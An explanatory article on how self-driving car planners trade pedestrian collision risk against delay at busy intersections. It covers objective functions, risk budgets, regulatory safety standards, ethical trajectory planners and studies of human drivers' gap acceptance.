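# Encoding human risk-taking in the objectives of self-driving cars at busy intersections

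## What a self-driving car has to decide at a busy intersection

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Companies now sell rides in such cars, often called robotaxis, with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of the difficult driving happens at intersections, where cars, cyclists and pedestrians need the same few metres of road at about the same time. Human drivers get through a crowded intersection partly by taking small risks: they creep forward to claim a place, turn through gaps that leave a second or two to spare, and start rolling before the last pedestrian has reached the kerb. Software does these things only if engineers have allowed for them in the rule it uses to compare manoeuvres, or have trained it on driving that includes them. How much of this risk-taking the rule should allow is partly an engineering question, but it is also a public one,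 because the people on the crosswalk never agreed to the risk.

Self-driving cars already face these decisions in a lot of traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sells more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to count about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Waymo's blog reports a total of over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. In November the company suspended paid freeway rides in every market after California barred its cars from state freeways, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). For now, its paying passengers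 therefore travel on surface streets, which have crosswalks.

Tesla's service reaches fewer places. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) lists eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where a supervising driver still rides along. Baidu's Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities in China and abroad by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. That figure does not separate driverless service from supervised service or testing. The report specifically describes fully driverless operation only in Shenzhen, Dubai and Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong operation is limited to tests.

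### From sensors to a choice of speed

Most driving software divides the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and margin of error. Prediction estimates where each road user may be over the next several seconds. For a pedestrian near a crosswalk, it may produce two outcomes, in which the person either keeps walking or waits, and give a probability for each. Engineers use the term "pedestrian intent" for the probability that the person means to cross in front of the car.

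The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It works on trajectories, which are candidate paths with a speed at each point. Two trajectories can follow the same line on the road and differ only in when the car slows down. This is usually the case at a crosswalk, because a turning car has little room to swerve and the planner mostly chooses its speed.

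A typical planning cycle goes like this:

1. The planner generates candidates. One common method takes the centre line of the turn, shifts it slightly left and right, and combines each shifted line with a range of speed profiles; ten lines and thirty profiles give 300 trajectories. Other planners start from a single trajectory and adjust it numerically until no small change improves it, or use a neural network to propose a handful.
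2. It throws out those that the car cannot physically follow, or that run into a wall or a parked car.
3. It scores the rest against the predicted futures of everyone nearby.
4. It passes the first moments of the best trajectory to the steering, motor and brakes.
5. It starts again with fresh sensor data.

The last step is called replanning, and planners do it several times a second. At ten plans a second, a car moving at 6 m/s covers 0.6 m between plans, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 cm. The car therefore follows only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it. If a plan holds speed for half a second and then brakes, the car can still decide whether to brake as the pedestrian's behaviour becomes clearer.

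A car that replans every tenth of a second can use up its braking room even though no single plan called for that. This happens if holding speed a little longer scores slightly better than braking now in every new plan. One safeguard is to accept only trajectories from which the car can still stop if the next prediction is worse.

### One car, one pedestrian, two and a half seconds

A car is turning at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), 15 m from a crosswalk. A pedestrian is walking towards the crosswalk at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, and is 3.5 m from the car's path. At these speeds, the car will reach the crosswalk in 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 seconds, and the pedestrian will reach the car's path in 3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5 seconds.

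The time to collision, the time until two road users hit each other if both keep their present speed and direction, is therefore 2.5 seconds. This measure is useful but sensitive to small changes in speed. If the pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s instead, they reach the car's path after 3.5 seconds, less than a fifth of a second after a car 5 m long has cleared it. Because the two would not collide on those assumptions, the time to collision is undefined, and the measure cannot distinguish this near miss from an empty street.

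What the car can still do about it depends on braking. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. From 6 m/s, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 36 ÷ 4 = 9 m, and hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 36 ÷ 12 = 3 m. With 15 m in hand the car has room for either, but not for long:

| Time from now | Car to crosswalk | Pedestrian to car's path | Braking needed to stop at the crosswalk |
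|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m | 3.5 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| 1 s | 9 m | 2.1 m | 2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 6 m | 1.4 m | 3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 3 m | 0.7 m | 6 m/s² |

After one second the car can no longer stop gently, and after two it can no longer stop even by braking hard. These times are upper limits because they leave out the delay between sensing and braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 1.2 m before it brakes. If the planner makes ten plans a second, it can update its prediction of the pedestrian's behavior about ten times while a gentle stop is still possible.

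If the pedestrian waits at the kerb, going ahead at 6 m/s harms no one and delays neither the passenger nor the driver behind. If the pedestrian walks on, they collide with the car. The car could try to get through first, but to have its rear bumper clear by the time the pedestrian arrives, it would have to accelerate at 1.6 m/s² and leave the crosswalk at 10 m/s, in the middle of a turn, with no margin. The people in the car get nearly all of the benefit of going, while the pedestrian bears nearly all of the risk.

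The car can let the pedestrian pass first by slowing down, without stopping. If the car's path is 2 m wide, the pedestrian is out of it after about 3.9 seconds. A car that brakes gently to 3 m/s reaches the crosswalk after 4.25 seconds, about 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian has left its path. If it brakes to 2 m/s instead, it arrives after 5.5 seconds, which leaves a gap of about 1.6 seconds. The lower speed delays the passenger by another 1.25 seconds and adds the same amount to the pedestrian's clearance. Many human drivers would accept the smaller gap, and Waymo's cars have moved some way in that direction. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported in 2025 that they had begun to roll once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway.

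Stopping gives the pedestrian the clearest signal and the most room. Braking from 6 m/s to a halt at 2 m/s² and then accelerating back at the same rate delays the passenger by three seconds, plus however long the car stands still. That wait may be short with one pedestrian, but at a busy corner the next person may already have stepped off the kerb, and the vehicles queued behind are delayed too.

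Stopping late and hard can injure the people in the car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that used US workplace-safety records and found dozens of injuries in 2025 among people test-driving for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and the most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that was not there. The records are incomplete, and test drivers use less finished software than passengers do, so the records are weak evidence of how often passengers get hurt. They do show that software can't treat braking as a harmless choice whenever it is in doubt. Hard braking can also endanger a driver following closely behind.

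### What goes into the score

To choose among these trajectories the planner needs a rule that turns each one into something it can compare. That rule is the objective function. When lower scores are better, engineers call it a cost; when higher scores are better, a reward. The contents vary from one developer to another but usually include the following:

- Collision risk: the probability of hitting someone, often multiplied by how bad the impact would be. Speed matters a great deal here, since a car at 6 m/s carries four times the energy of the same car at 3 m/s.
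- Progress: how far along its route the car gets, or how many seconds it loses.
- Comfort: penalties for strong acceleration and braking, and for jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and is what throws a standing bus passenger off balance.
- Traffic law: yielding at crosswalks, obeying signals, keeping to the lane and the speed limit.
- Courtesy: what the car imposes on others, such as making a cyclist brake or standing across a crosswalk so that people have to walk around it.

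In the simplest design, the planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds them up, so the weights determine how much risk the car takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision. In the example, slowing to 2 m/s delays the car's arrival by 3 seconds, for a penalty of 3 points. The expected penalty for going ahead is 1,000 times the probability of a collision. If we ignore the other terms and treat slowing down as free of risk, the planner goes ahead whenever that probability is below 3 in 1,000. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000,000 points lowers the threshold to 3 in a million. The first pair of weights therefore permits a 3-in-1,000 chance of running somebody over to save three seconds. Few people would approve that policy, but an engineer who tuned the weights until the car "felt natural" on a test route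 might never have seen it written out.

Engineers can read hand-written weights in the code and calculate how they trade risk against delay. Many developers now train neural networks to produce or rank trajectories, often from recordings of human driving, and some train a single network to go from sensor data to trajectory with no separate prediction step. These networks still trade risk against delay. If the human drivers in the recordings habitually passed 0.3 seconds behind pedestrians, a network that imitates them well will do the same, even though no line of code contains a weight for a second of delay. Engineers then have to infer that weight from how the car behaves across many situations. Hybrid designs, in which a network proposes trajectories and a written rule rejects some of them, are also common.

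### Why a crowd is harder than one person

A cautious planner loses little more than a few seconds when there is a single pedestrian in clear view. Caution is not such an easy solution at a dense intersection.

Part of the difficulty is the number of people. If each of ten people near the crosswalk has a 1 percent chance of stepping into the car's path, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With thirty people it is 26 percent. People in groups tend to move together, so the true figures differ, but the chance still rises with more people. A planner that must allow for all of them may find no trajectory good enough and stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. More people also require more computation, since ten people with two options each make 1,024 possible combinations of actions.

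The car also has to decide how fast to approach areas its sensors cannot see. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb until the car is 4 m from the crosswalk. At 6 m/s, with a 0.2-second delay before braking, the car needs 4.2 m to stop even if it brakes hard, so it could not stop in time for a pedestrian who appears from behind the van. At 3.6 m/s, gentle braking is enough. The planner therefore has to slow the car for a pedestrian it has not detected and who is usually not there. Edging forward improves the view but puts the front of the car where that pedestrian would walk.

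Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver turning across oncoming traffic must yield to people on the crosswalk but must not block the intersection. If pedestrians are still crossing as the light changes, the driver has to break one of these rules. A double-parked truck creates a similar conflict between staying in the lane and keeping traffic moving. Human drivers judge which violation matters less, and a self-driving car's objective function has to contain an equivalent judgement, whether or not anyone intended it.

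Finally, people respond to the car. The pedestrian in the example may be watching the same 15 m shrink and deciding whether to cross. They are more likely to step out if the car slows early and more likely to wait if it holds its speed. The predicted probability that they step out therefore depends partly on what the planner does next. Software that treats this probability as fixed will misjudge the situation, and may leave the car waiting for an opening that a slight forward movement would have created. The opposite mistake is worse, because a planner that relies on people giving way will score driving at them as safe even when someone has not seen the car.

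## Setting how much risk is acceptable, and to whom

In the example, slowing to 2 m/s puts the pedestrian in far less danger than going ahead at 6 m/s, but some danger remains. Sensors miss people, brakes fail, and pedestrians sometimes start running. Before engineers can write an objective function, somebody has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable and how much may fall on people outside the car.

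### Four possible standards

The easiest standard to meet is the average human driver. A fleet passes if it hurts fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same roads. This is fairly simple to check with crash statistics, and it allows self-driving cars onto the road as soon as they would reduce injuries overall. But according to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles, average drivers include people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. A car could beat that average and still hit pedestrians whom any sober, attentive driver would have avoided.

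Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (*Statement of safety principles*) requires the transport secretary to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's draft principles of June 2026 set "equivalent" as the minimum. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison and matches a draft United Nations regulation, which the department expects to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. In workshops the department commissioned, members of the public accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was stricter than matching the average driver.

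They also found it vague, and nobody has produced an agreed definition. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others doubted that the cars could reach it. Industry respondents replied that nobody could measure a higher standard, and the department expects that a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. The standard does not specify a collision probability, so engineers have to build a model of a careful and competent driver, called a reference driver, and compare the car with it.

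Germany's ethics commission, in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), asked for a "positive balance of risks". Under its rules, the state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. If it does, risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep it off the road. This has the advantage of allowing an imperfect system that saves lives. But the balance can be positive even if some people end up worse off, so the commission added that protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian considerations.

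Another option is to require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, a standard familiar from British workplace safety law. Developers have to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the risk it removes is worth, regardless of how safely humans drive. The German commission came close to this standard when it wrote that the technology should prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". The standard suits a technology that is still improving, because it requires practicable improvements even after cars become safer than human drivers. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, which means comparing injuries with money and delay. Slowing to 2 m/s for a pedestrian is clearly practicable once, but whether it is reasonable at every crosswalk in a city depends on the value placed on a few seconds of delay.

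These standards can be combined. A regulator could use a human benchmark as the minimum and require reasonable improvements beyond it.

### Turning a fleet target into a risk budget

The UK department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. It would take large volumes of driving to test, Britain has no large driverless fleets yet, and crash figures arrive only after the authorities have approved the car. A planner still needs a number. Engineers can derive a risk budget, the largest collision probability allowed per encounter if the whole fleet is to meet its safety target, in three steps:

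1. Choose the harm and its rate. Suppose the fleet may injure one pedestrian per million miles.
2. Estimate the exposure. Suppose a car has two encounters per mile with pedestrians who might cross its path. That makes two million encounters in a million miles.
3. Divide the injuries by the encounters. One injury in two million encounters is 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million per encounter.

Both inputs are illustrative, and the injury rate is too generous. Waymo reports 76 fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities, a 93 percent reduction. This implies about 82 crashes for human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the distance as more than 220 million miles, so the human rate is about 0.37 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. An earlier Waymo release reported 62 fewer crashes, a 92 percent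 reduction. Over the 170.7 million miles given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), that implies a human rate of about 0.39. Both rates depend on Waymo's own estimate of how humans would have driven, but they agree closely.

The number of injuries also depends on how much the fleet drives. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, puts Waymo's driving at more than 4 million miles a week. For a fleet of that size, still assuming two encounters per mile, the figures are:

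| Basis | Pedestrian injury crashes per million miles | Risk per encounter | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative target | 1 | 5 in 10 million | 4 |
| Human benchmark | 0.37 | 1.9 in 10 million | 1.5 |

A fleet that used up the illustrative budget would injure pedestrians almost three times as often as human drivers do, so it would fail even the average-driver standard.

The budget is an average across encounters that carry different risks. If 99 in 100 carry almost no risk, because the pedestrian is standing well back or the car has already stopped, the fleet can meet its target even if the remaining one carries a risk of 5 in 100,000. The pedestrian in that encounter then bears nearly all the risk. Where there are twenty encounters per mile, the same target allows only 5 in 100 million for each, so a limit set in a quiet suburb would allow ten times too many injuries downtown.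 The planner's decisions can use only part of the budget, because faulty sensors and brakes also injure people.

In the example, a car that holds 6 m/s past the last point where it can stop would meet the budget only if it were 99.99995 percent certain that the pedestrian will wait, assuming that a collision would injure them. A brief look at someone near a kerb cannot justify that much confidence, but the car can meet the budget by keeping enough room to stop. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the pedestrian walks on, and that the car then fails to notice and brake in time in 5 cases out of a million. The probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.000005, or 5 in 10 million.

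### Whose risk counts

This budget covers only pedestrians, but the car also puts cyclists, other drivers and its own passengers at risk, and a manoeuvre that protects one of them may endanger another. To compare such effects, engineers usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is a risk of one expected death.

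In a collision between a car and a pedestrian, the two sides suffer very different harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate harm from how much each party's speed changes in the crash. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If the car in the example weighs 2,000 kg and hits an 80 kg pedestrian at a right angle, the pedestrian's speed changes by 5.9 m/s and the car's by 0.24 m/s. Curves fitted to US crash records then convert the change in speed into a harm value between 0 and 1, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them.

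An objective that includes only the risk to the car and its passengers would treat running over a pedestrian as a minor collision. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favor such an objective because, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when the objective includes other people's risk. They gave the same planner three different risk costs:

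- Egoistic: J_e = (w/N) Σ γ R(car), the risk to the car from each of the other road users.
- Altruistic: J_a = (w/N) Σ γ R(other), the risk that the car imposes on each of them.
- Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

The sums run over all N other road users and every time step of the plan. The factor γ can give less weight to risks later in the plan, and w weighs risk against the planner's other aim of staying close to a desired path and speed. The risk to another road user depends partly on how well they can predict the car. For example, a sudden lane change is riskier for a driver who has the car in their blind spot than for one who can see it.

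The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 based on recordings from a US highway. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective planners stopped to let it pass. Across all scenarios, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with the egoistic one, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. It made almost as much progress as the egoistic planner, averaging about 52 m in the T-junction scenarios. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk, exposing its own car to much more danger without making others consistently much safer.

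The collective planner could also be assertive. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

These percentages are changes in the planner's own risk scores, not in crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, and the scenarios covered vehicles turning, merging and keeping lane. Tolksdorf and colleagues also simplified the speeds in their harm calculation, and they expect a fuller model to show more unequal risks. The difference in harm matters a great deal at a crosswalk, where a collision changes the pedestrian's speed 25 times as much as the car's. The study supports including both sides' risk in the objective, but it doesn't show how much a pedestrian would gain.

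### Geisslinger's ethical planner

Geisslinger and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) included rules for distributing risk among road users in their planner's objective. The planner calculates the risk to every road user on each candidate trajectory. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk and ranks the rest by risk, comfort and progress. If no valid trajectory remains, it returns to the ones it set aside and ranks them by risk alone.

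The maximum is one of five principles. The other four make up the risk part of the score:

- Overall risk: the average risk of everyone involved.
- Equality: the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- Priority for the worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility: a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

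In an invented example, a planner chooses between two trajectories. On trajectory A, the passenger faces a risk of 1 in a million and the pedestrian 5 in a million. On trajectory B, the figures are 4 and 3. A planner that minimises average risk picks A, because its average is 3 and B's is 3.5. If the planner adds the difference between the two people's risks to the average, A scores 3 + 4 = 7 and B scores 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, so it picks B. But this planner would also choose a trajectory on which both people face 6 in a million, which scores 6, over A, even though both would be worse off. An equality term therefore needs a small weight, or a rule against making everyone worse off.

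The responsibility discount is the most contentious of these terms at a crosswalk. Without it, people might deliberately step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. But a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge. They keep the discount below 100 percent, and they assign motor vehicles some responsibility even when the vehicles are driven well, because their mass makes them dangerous.

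The researchers compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only its own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated crashes were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because it did about as much total harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one, although there were few crashes to compare. The other road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. They weighted the other principles equally and did not propose a value for the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should decide.

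The paper started a debate. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised its use of ethical principles. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that the planner uses some principles out of context and that some of them can conflict. They add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view and misses differences between road users. This point is fair about what each person can see but less fair about harm, because the formula above gives very different results for the car and the pedestrian.

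*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) moves the problem of setting acceptable risk to software that learns by trial and error, on the grounds that ethical choices should not be limited to rare emergencies. It also describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their risks in that order. A later book by Paulo and Kirchmair, which Hölzer reviews in *Enter Technico* (2025), argues that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars protect.

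### Hidden shifts and hidden prices

A fleet can have fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers and still be more dangerous to pedestrians. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a difference of 707, which implies a human total of about 862. Only about 82 of those would have injured a pedestrian. A hypothetical fleet that doubled the pedestrian crashes to 164 and halved the other 780 to 390 would have 554 in total, 36 percent below the human figure, and so would show a positive balance of risk. Waymo actually reports a larger reduction for pedestrians than for injury crashes as a whole, but a target that covers only the total would accept either result.

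Goodall uses a patent to describe how such a shift could begin. To minimise total harm, a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, although nobody had agreed to this. Minimising total harm can even penalise cautious people, because a car forced to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet.

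People who defend judging safety by average risk can reply that every traffic rule shifts some risk between road users, and that more people would die if a large overall gain were blocked to prevent a small local loss. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepted software that minimises the number of victims, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user equally. That condition is very hard to meet if taken literally, since even Waymo's reported reductions range from 93 percent for pedestrians to 84 percent for cyclists. Under the Department for Transport's draft principles, cars should instead avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Designers can apply this standard by giving pedestrians and cyclists their own risk budgets alongside the total.

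Averaging inside the planner can also hide a high risk to one person. The altruistic cost in Tolksdorf's study divides by the number of road users. If nine people in no danger join a pedestrian who is at risk, that pedestrian's risk counts for a tenth as much against the car's progress. Geisslinger's average has a similar flaw, although the term for the worst-off partly offsets it. At a crowded crosswalk, a designer would do better to add a limit on the risk to any one person.

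Many people object to assigning injury a numerical value. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that assigns 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian and 10 to losing a camera's view. Multiplying points by probability gives one point for both a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 1-in-10 chance of losing the view. The patent's numbers are only examples, but they would understandably offend people.

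A self-driving car still gives risk some weight when that weight isn't written in its code, but the weight is hidden, as in a neural network that imitates human drivers. Designers who rank the rules instead of adding them up must still choose an acceptable level of risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the preferred trajectory changes with this level. One of its examples allows a collision probability of 0.001, which is 2,000 times the illustrative budget. Goodall argues for writing the weights explicitly so that investigators can trace them after a crash and engineers can correct them.

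Public agencies already publish dollar values for safety and time. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a person's time. At those rates, three seconds of one passenger's time are worth about 1.1 cents, the same as avoiding a 1-in-850-million chance of a death. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, with two encounters per mile, a three-second delay at every encounter would cost about $89,000 a week. The delay would be worthwhile if it prevented one death every two years, even before counting injuries, though delays to other traffic would raise the cost.

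Goodall warns against using these dollar values of life when a death is nearly certain. Agencies use them to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks spread over many people, but paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill a person. He suggests that the price of a life should rise faster than the probability of death, so that a planner could accept a tiny risk to save time, but no amount of saved time would justify a large one.

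## Measuring the risks that human drivers take

Any standard that compares a self-driving car with a human driver depends on knowing what human drivers do. Researchers can time the gaps that drivers take and measure how closely they pass other people, but drivers can't report the collision probability they accept at a crosswalk because they have never worked it out.

### Gaps and lags

A driver waiting to turn looks for a gap, which is the time between one road user clearing the place where their paths cross and the next one reaching it. The time until the first road user arrives is a lag. In the example, the car faces a lag of 2.5 seconds before the pedestrian reaches its path. Engineers call the choice to go or wait "gap acceptance", and the critical gap is the length at which a driver is equally likely to do either. Researchers can't observe the critical gap directly. A driver who rejects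 a 4-second gap and then accepts a 7-second one shows only that their limit is between the two, so researchers collect many such decisions and fit a curve to them.

A common choice is the logistic curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = α + β_g·g + β_w·w

Here g is the length of the gap and w is the time the driver has already waited, both in seconds. The coefficients α, β_g and β_w are estimated from the data. The probability is one half when U is zero, so the critical gap is −(α + β_w·w) / β_g.

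*Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) used this method and two others on 1,170 accepted and rejected gaps and lags. The data came from instrumented cars on 466 ordinary trips through 60 T-intersections without signals in Washington state and North Carolina. The critical gap was 5.3 seconds for right turns and 6.2 seconds for left turns. Drivers tended to accept a given gap more readily after waiting more than 9 seconds, and less readily in bad weather. With another vehicle in front or behind, the critical gap for left turns fell from 6.3 to 5.9 seconds, perhaps because drivers felt hurried, but for right turns it rose slightly.

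With invented coefficients of β_g = 1, β_w = 0.05 and α = −6.2, a driver who has just arrived has a critical gap of 6.2 seconds. For a 5-second gap, U is −1.2, and the driver accepts 23 percent of the time. After a 20-second wait, U is −0.2 and the driver accepts the same gap 45 percent of the time. The critical gap falls by one second for every 20 seconds of waiting, so it is now 5.2 seconds.

These drivers were looking for gaps between cars, where a mistake could get them hit, so the same 5 or 6 seconds may not apply at a crosswalk.

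### Turning across a crosswalk

Alhajyaseen, Asano and Nakamura filmed drivers turning across crosswalks at several signalised intersections in Japan, according to *Pedestrian safety*, a page of research abstracts from An-Najah National University. Drivers accepted shorter gaps and lags with pedestrians coming from the near side of the crosswalk than with those from the far side. They were willing to go ahead of an approaching pedestrian with little time to spare, but were more careful about passing between two. They also drove significantly faster when going ahead of a single pedestrian, which made conflicts more severe at quiet crosswalks than at busy ones.

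Researchers often measure near misses by post-encroachment time, the time between the first road user leaving the collision zone and the second entering it. *Driving With Hemianopia X*, a study of drivers who have lost half their field of vision, classes anything under 1 second as unsafe. By that threshold, slowing to 2 m/s in the example is safe, but slowing to 3 m/s is unsafe because the car passes only 0.3 seconds behind the pedestrian.

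Singleton, Mekker and colleagues (2023), in *Right-Turn Safety for Walking/Bicycling*, filmed 34 signalised intersections in Utah and observed 4,198 pedestrian crossings. They counted 1,683 potential conflicts, in which a pedestrian and a right-turning vehicle passed through the same spot within ten seconds. In about 350 of these (21 percent), the two passed no more than three seconds apart. Around half of the drivers showed no obvious reaction. Conflicts were more severe when pedestrians were in smaller groups, when they were leaving the kerb, and when more vehicles were queuing to turn right. The most severe tended to be those in which the driver passed behind the pedestrian or braked, or the pedestrian sped up.

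*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) instead measures the shortest time the car would have needed to reach the pedestrian while that person was crossing its path. The median was 2.84 seconds, and drivers seemed to avoid going below a margin that felt comfortable. To leave 2.84 seconds, the car in the example would have to slow to about 1.45 m/s, roughly the pedestrian's pace. This measure projects the car's current speed forward, while Singleton and colleagues timed what actually happened, so engineers shouldn't mix the two sets of figures.

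Yielding rates vary too much to provide a single human benchmark. *Conditions that Influence Drivers' Yielding Behavior in Turning Vehicles at Intersections* cites a 2005 dissertation by Karkee in which more than 26 percent of drivers turning right on green did not yield when a pedestrian was present. Streetsblog USA's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018) reports that researchers watched 364 drivers at 20 Milwaukee intersections without signals or stop signs, and only 16 percent yielded as the law required.

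The rate also depends on whom researchers count. In *Modeling Factors Influencing Motorcycle Riders' Decision When Facing Pedestrians*, Sutantaviboon and Kanitpong (2026) filmed 1,957 motorcyclists at eight Bangkok crosswalks away from intersections, and 54 percent stopped. They cite an earlier study in which only 8 percent of motorcyclists yielded at such crosswalks. They left out riders who changed lanes or passed behind a pedestrian without stopping, which may explain part of the difference.

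Road layout may also matter. Singleton and colleagues suspect that features built for cars, such as double right-turn lanes, discourage drivers from yielding. A good way to check this is to film an intersection before and after a change. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Pedestrian Safety Impacts of Dedicated Right Turn Lanes* (2026) describes a study that did so between 2023 and 2025 at an intersection that gained two right-turn lanes.

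### Many close calls, few crashes

From 2010 to 2019, around 2,000 signalised intersections in Utah had 1,035 crashes between pedestrians and right-turning vehicles, or about one per intersection every 19 years. Singleton and colleagues recorded an average of ten encounters at each intersection they filmed in which a pedestrian and a right-turning vehicle came within three seconds of each other.

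Drivers therefore get very little feedback on how dangerous a habit is. Suppose a driver turns too close to a pedestrian once a day, with a 5-in-100,000 chance of injuring the pedestrian each time. That is a hundred times the illustrative risk budget, yet about half the drivers with this habit would go 40 years without injuring anyone, and would probably consider themselves safe drivers. A fleet that took the same risk in each of 8 million encounters a week would injure about 400 people a week. The absence of crashes in recordings of human driving is therefore very weak evidence that the driving is safe enough to copy.

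### The driver's risk field

A critical gap describes one kind of decision, whereas Kolekar and colleagues, in *Nature Communications* (2020), looked for a principle that would explain driving in many situations. They started from a 1970s theory that defines perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. In this theory, drivers correct their course or speed only when perceived risk rises above a personal threshold, rather than trying to minimise it.

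The model represents subjective probability as a field on the road ahead, centred on the arc that the car will follow if the driver holds the steering wheel still. At a distance s along the arc and d to one side of it, the field has the value

a(s) × exp(−d² / 2σ(s)²), where a(s) = p(s − v·t)² and σ(s) = (m + k|δ|)s + c

Here v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and δ is the steering angle. The constants p, m, k and c set the field's height and width, and k can differ between the inside and outside of a bend. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at distance v·t. It widens with distance and with sharper steering, because both make the driver less sure where the car will end up.

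Each object in the scene has a cost. Kolekar and colleagues gave the car's own lane a cost of 0 and the area outside it a cost of 500, and suggested that another car might cost 4,000 and a tree 8,000. The perceived risk is the sum, over every point, of the field multiplied by the cost. The simulated driver accelerates towards a desired speed when this risk is below the threshold. When the risk is above the threshold, the driver steers just enough to bring it back down, and slows only if steering is not enough.

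Slowing down shortens the field. If the driver looks 3.5 seconds ahead, the field reaches 21 m at 6 m/s, far enough to include a crosswalk 15 m away. At 4 m/s it reaches only 14 m, so the crosswalk adds nothing to the perceived risk.

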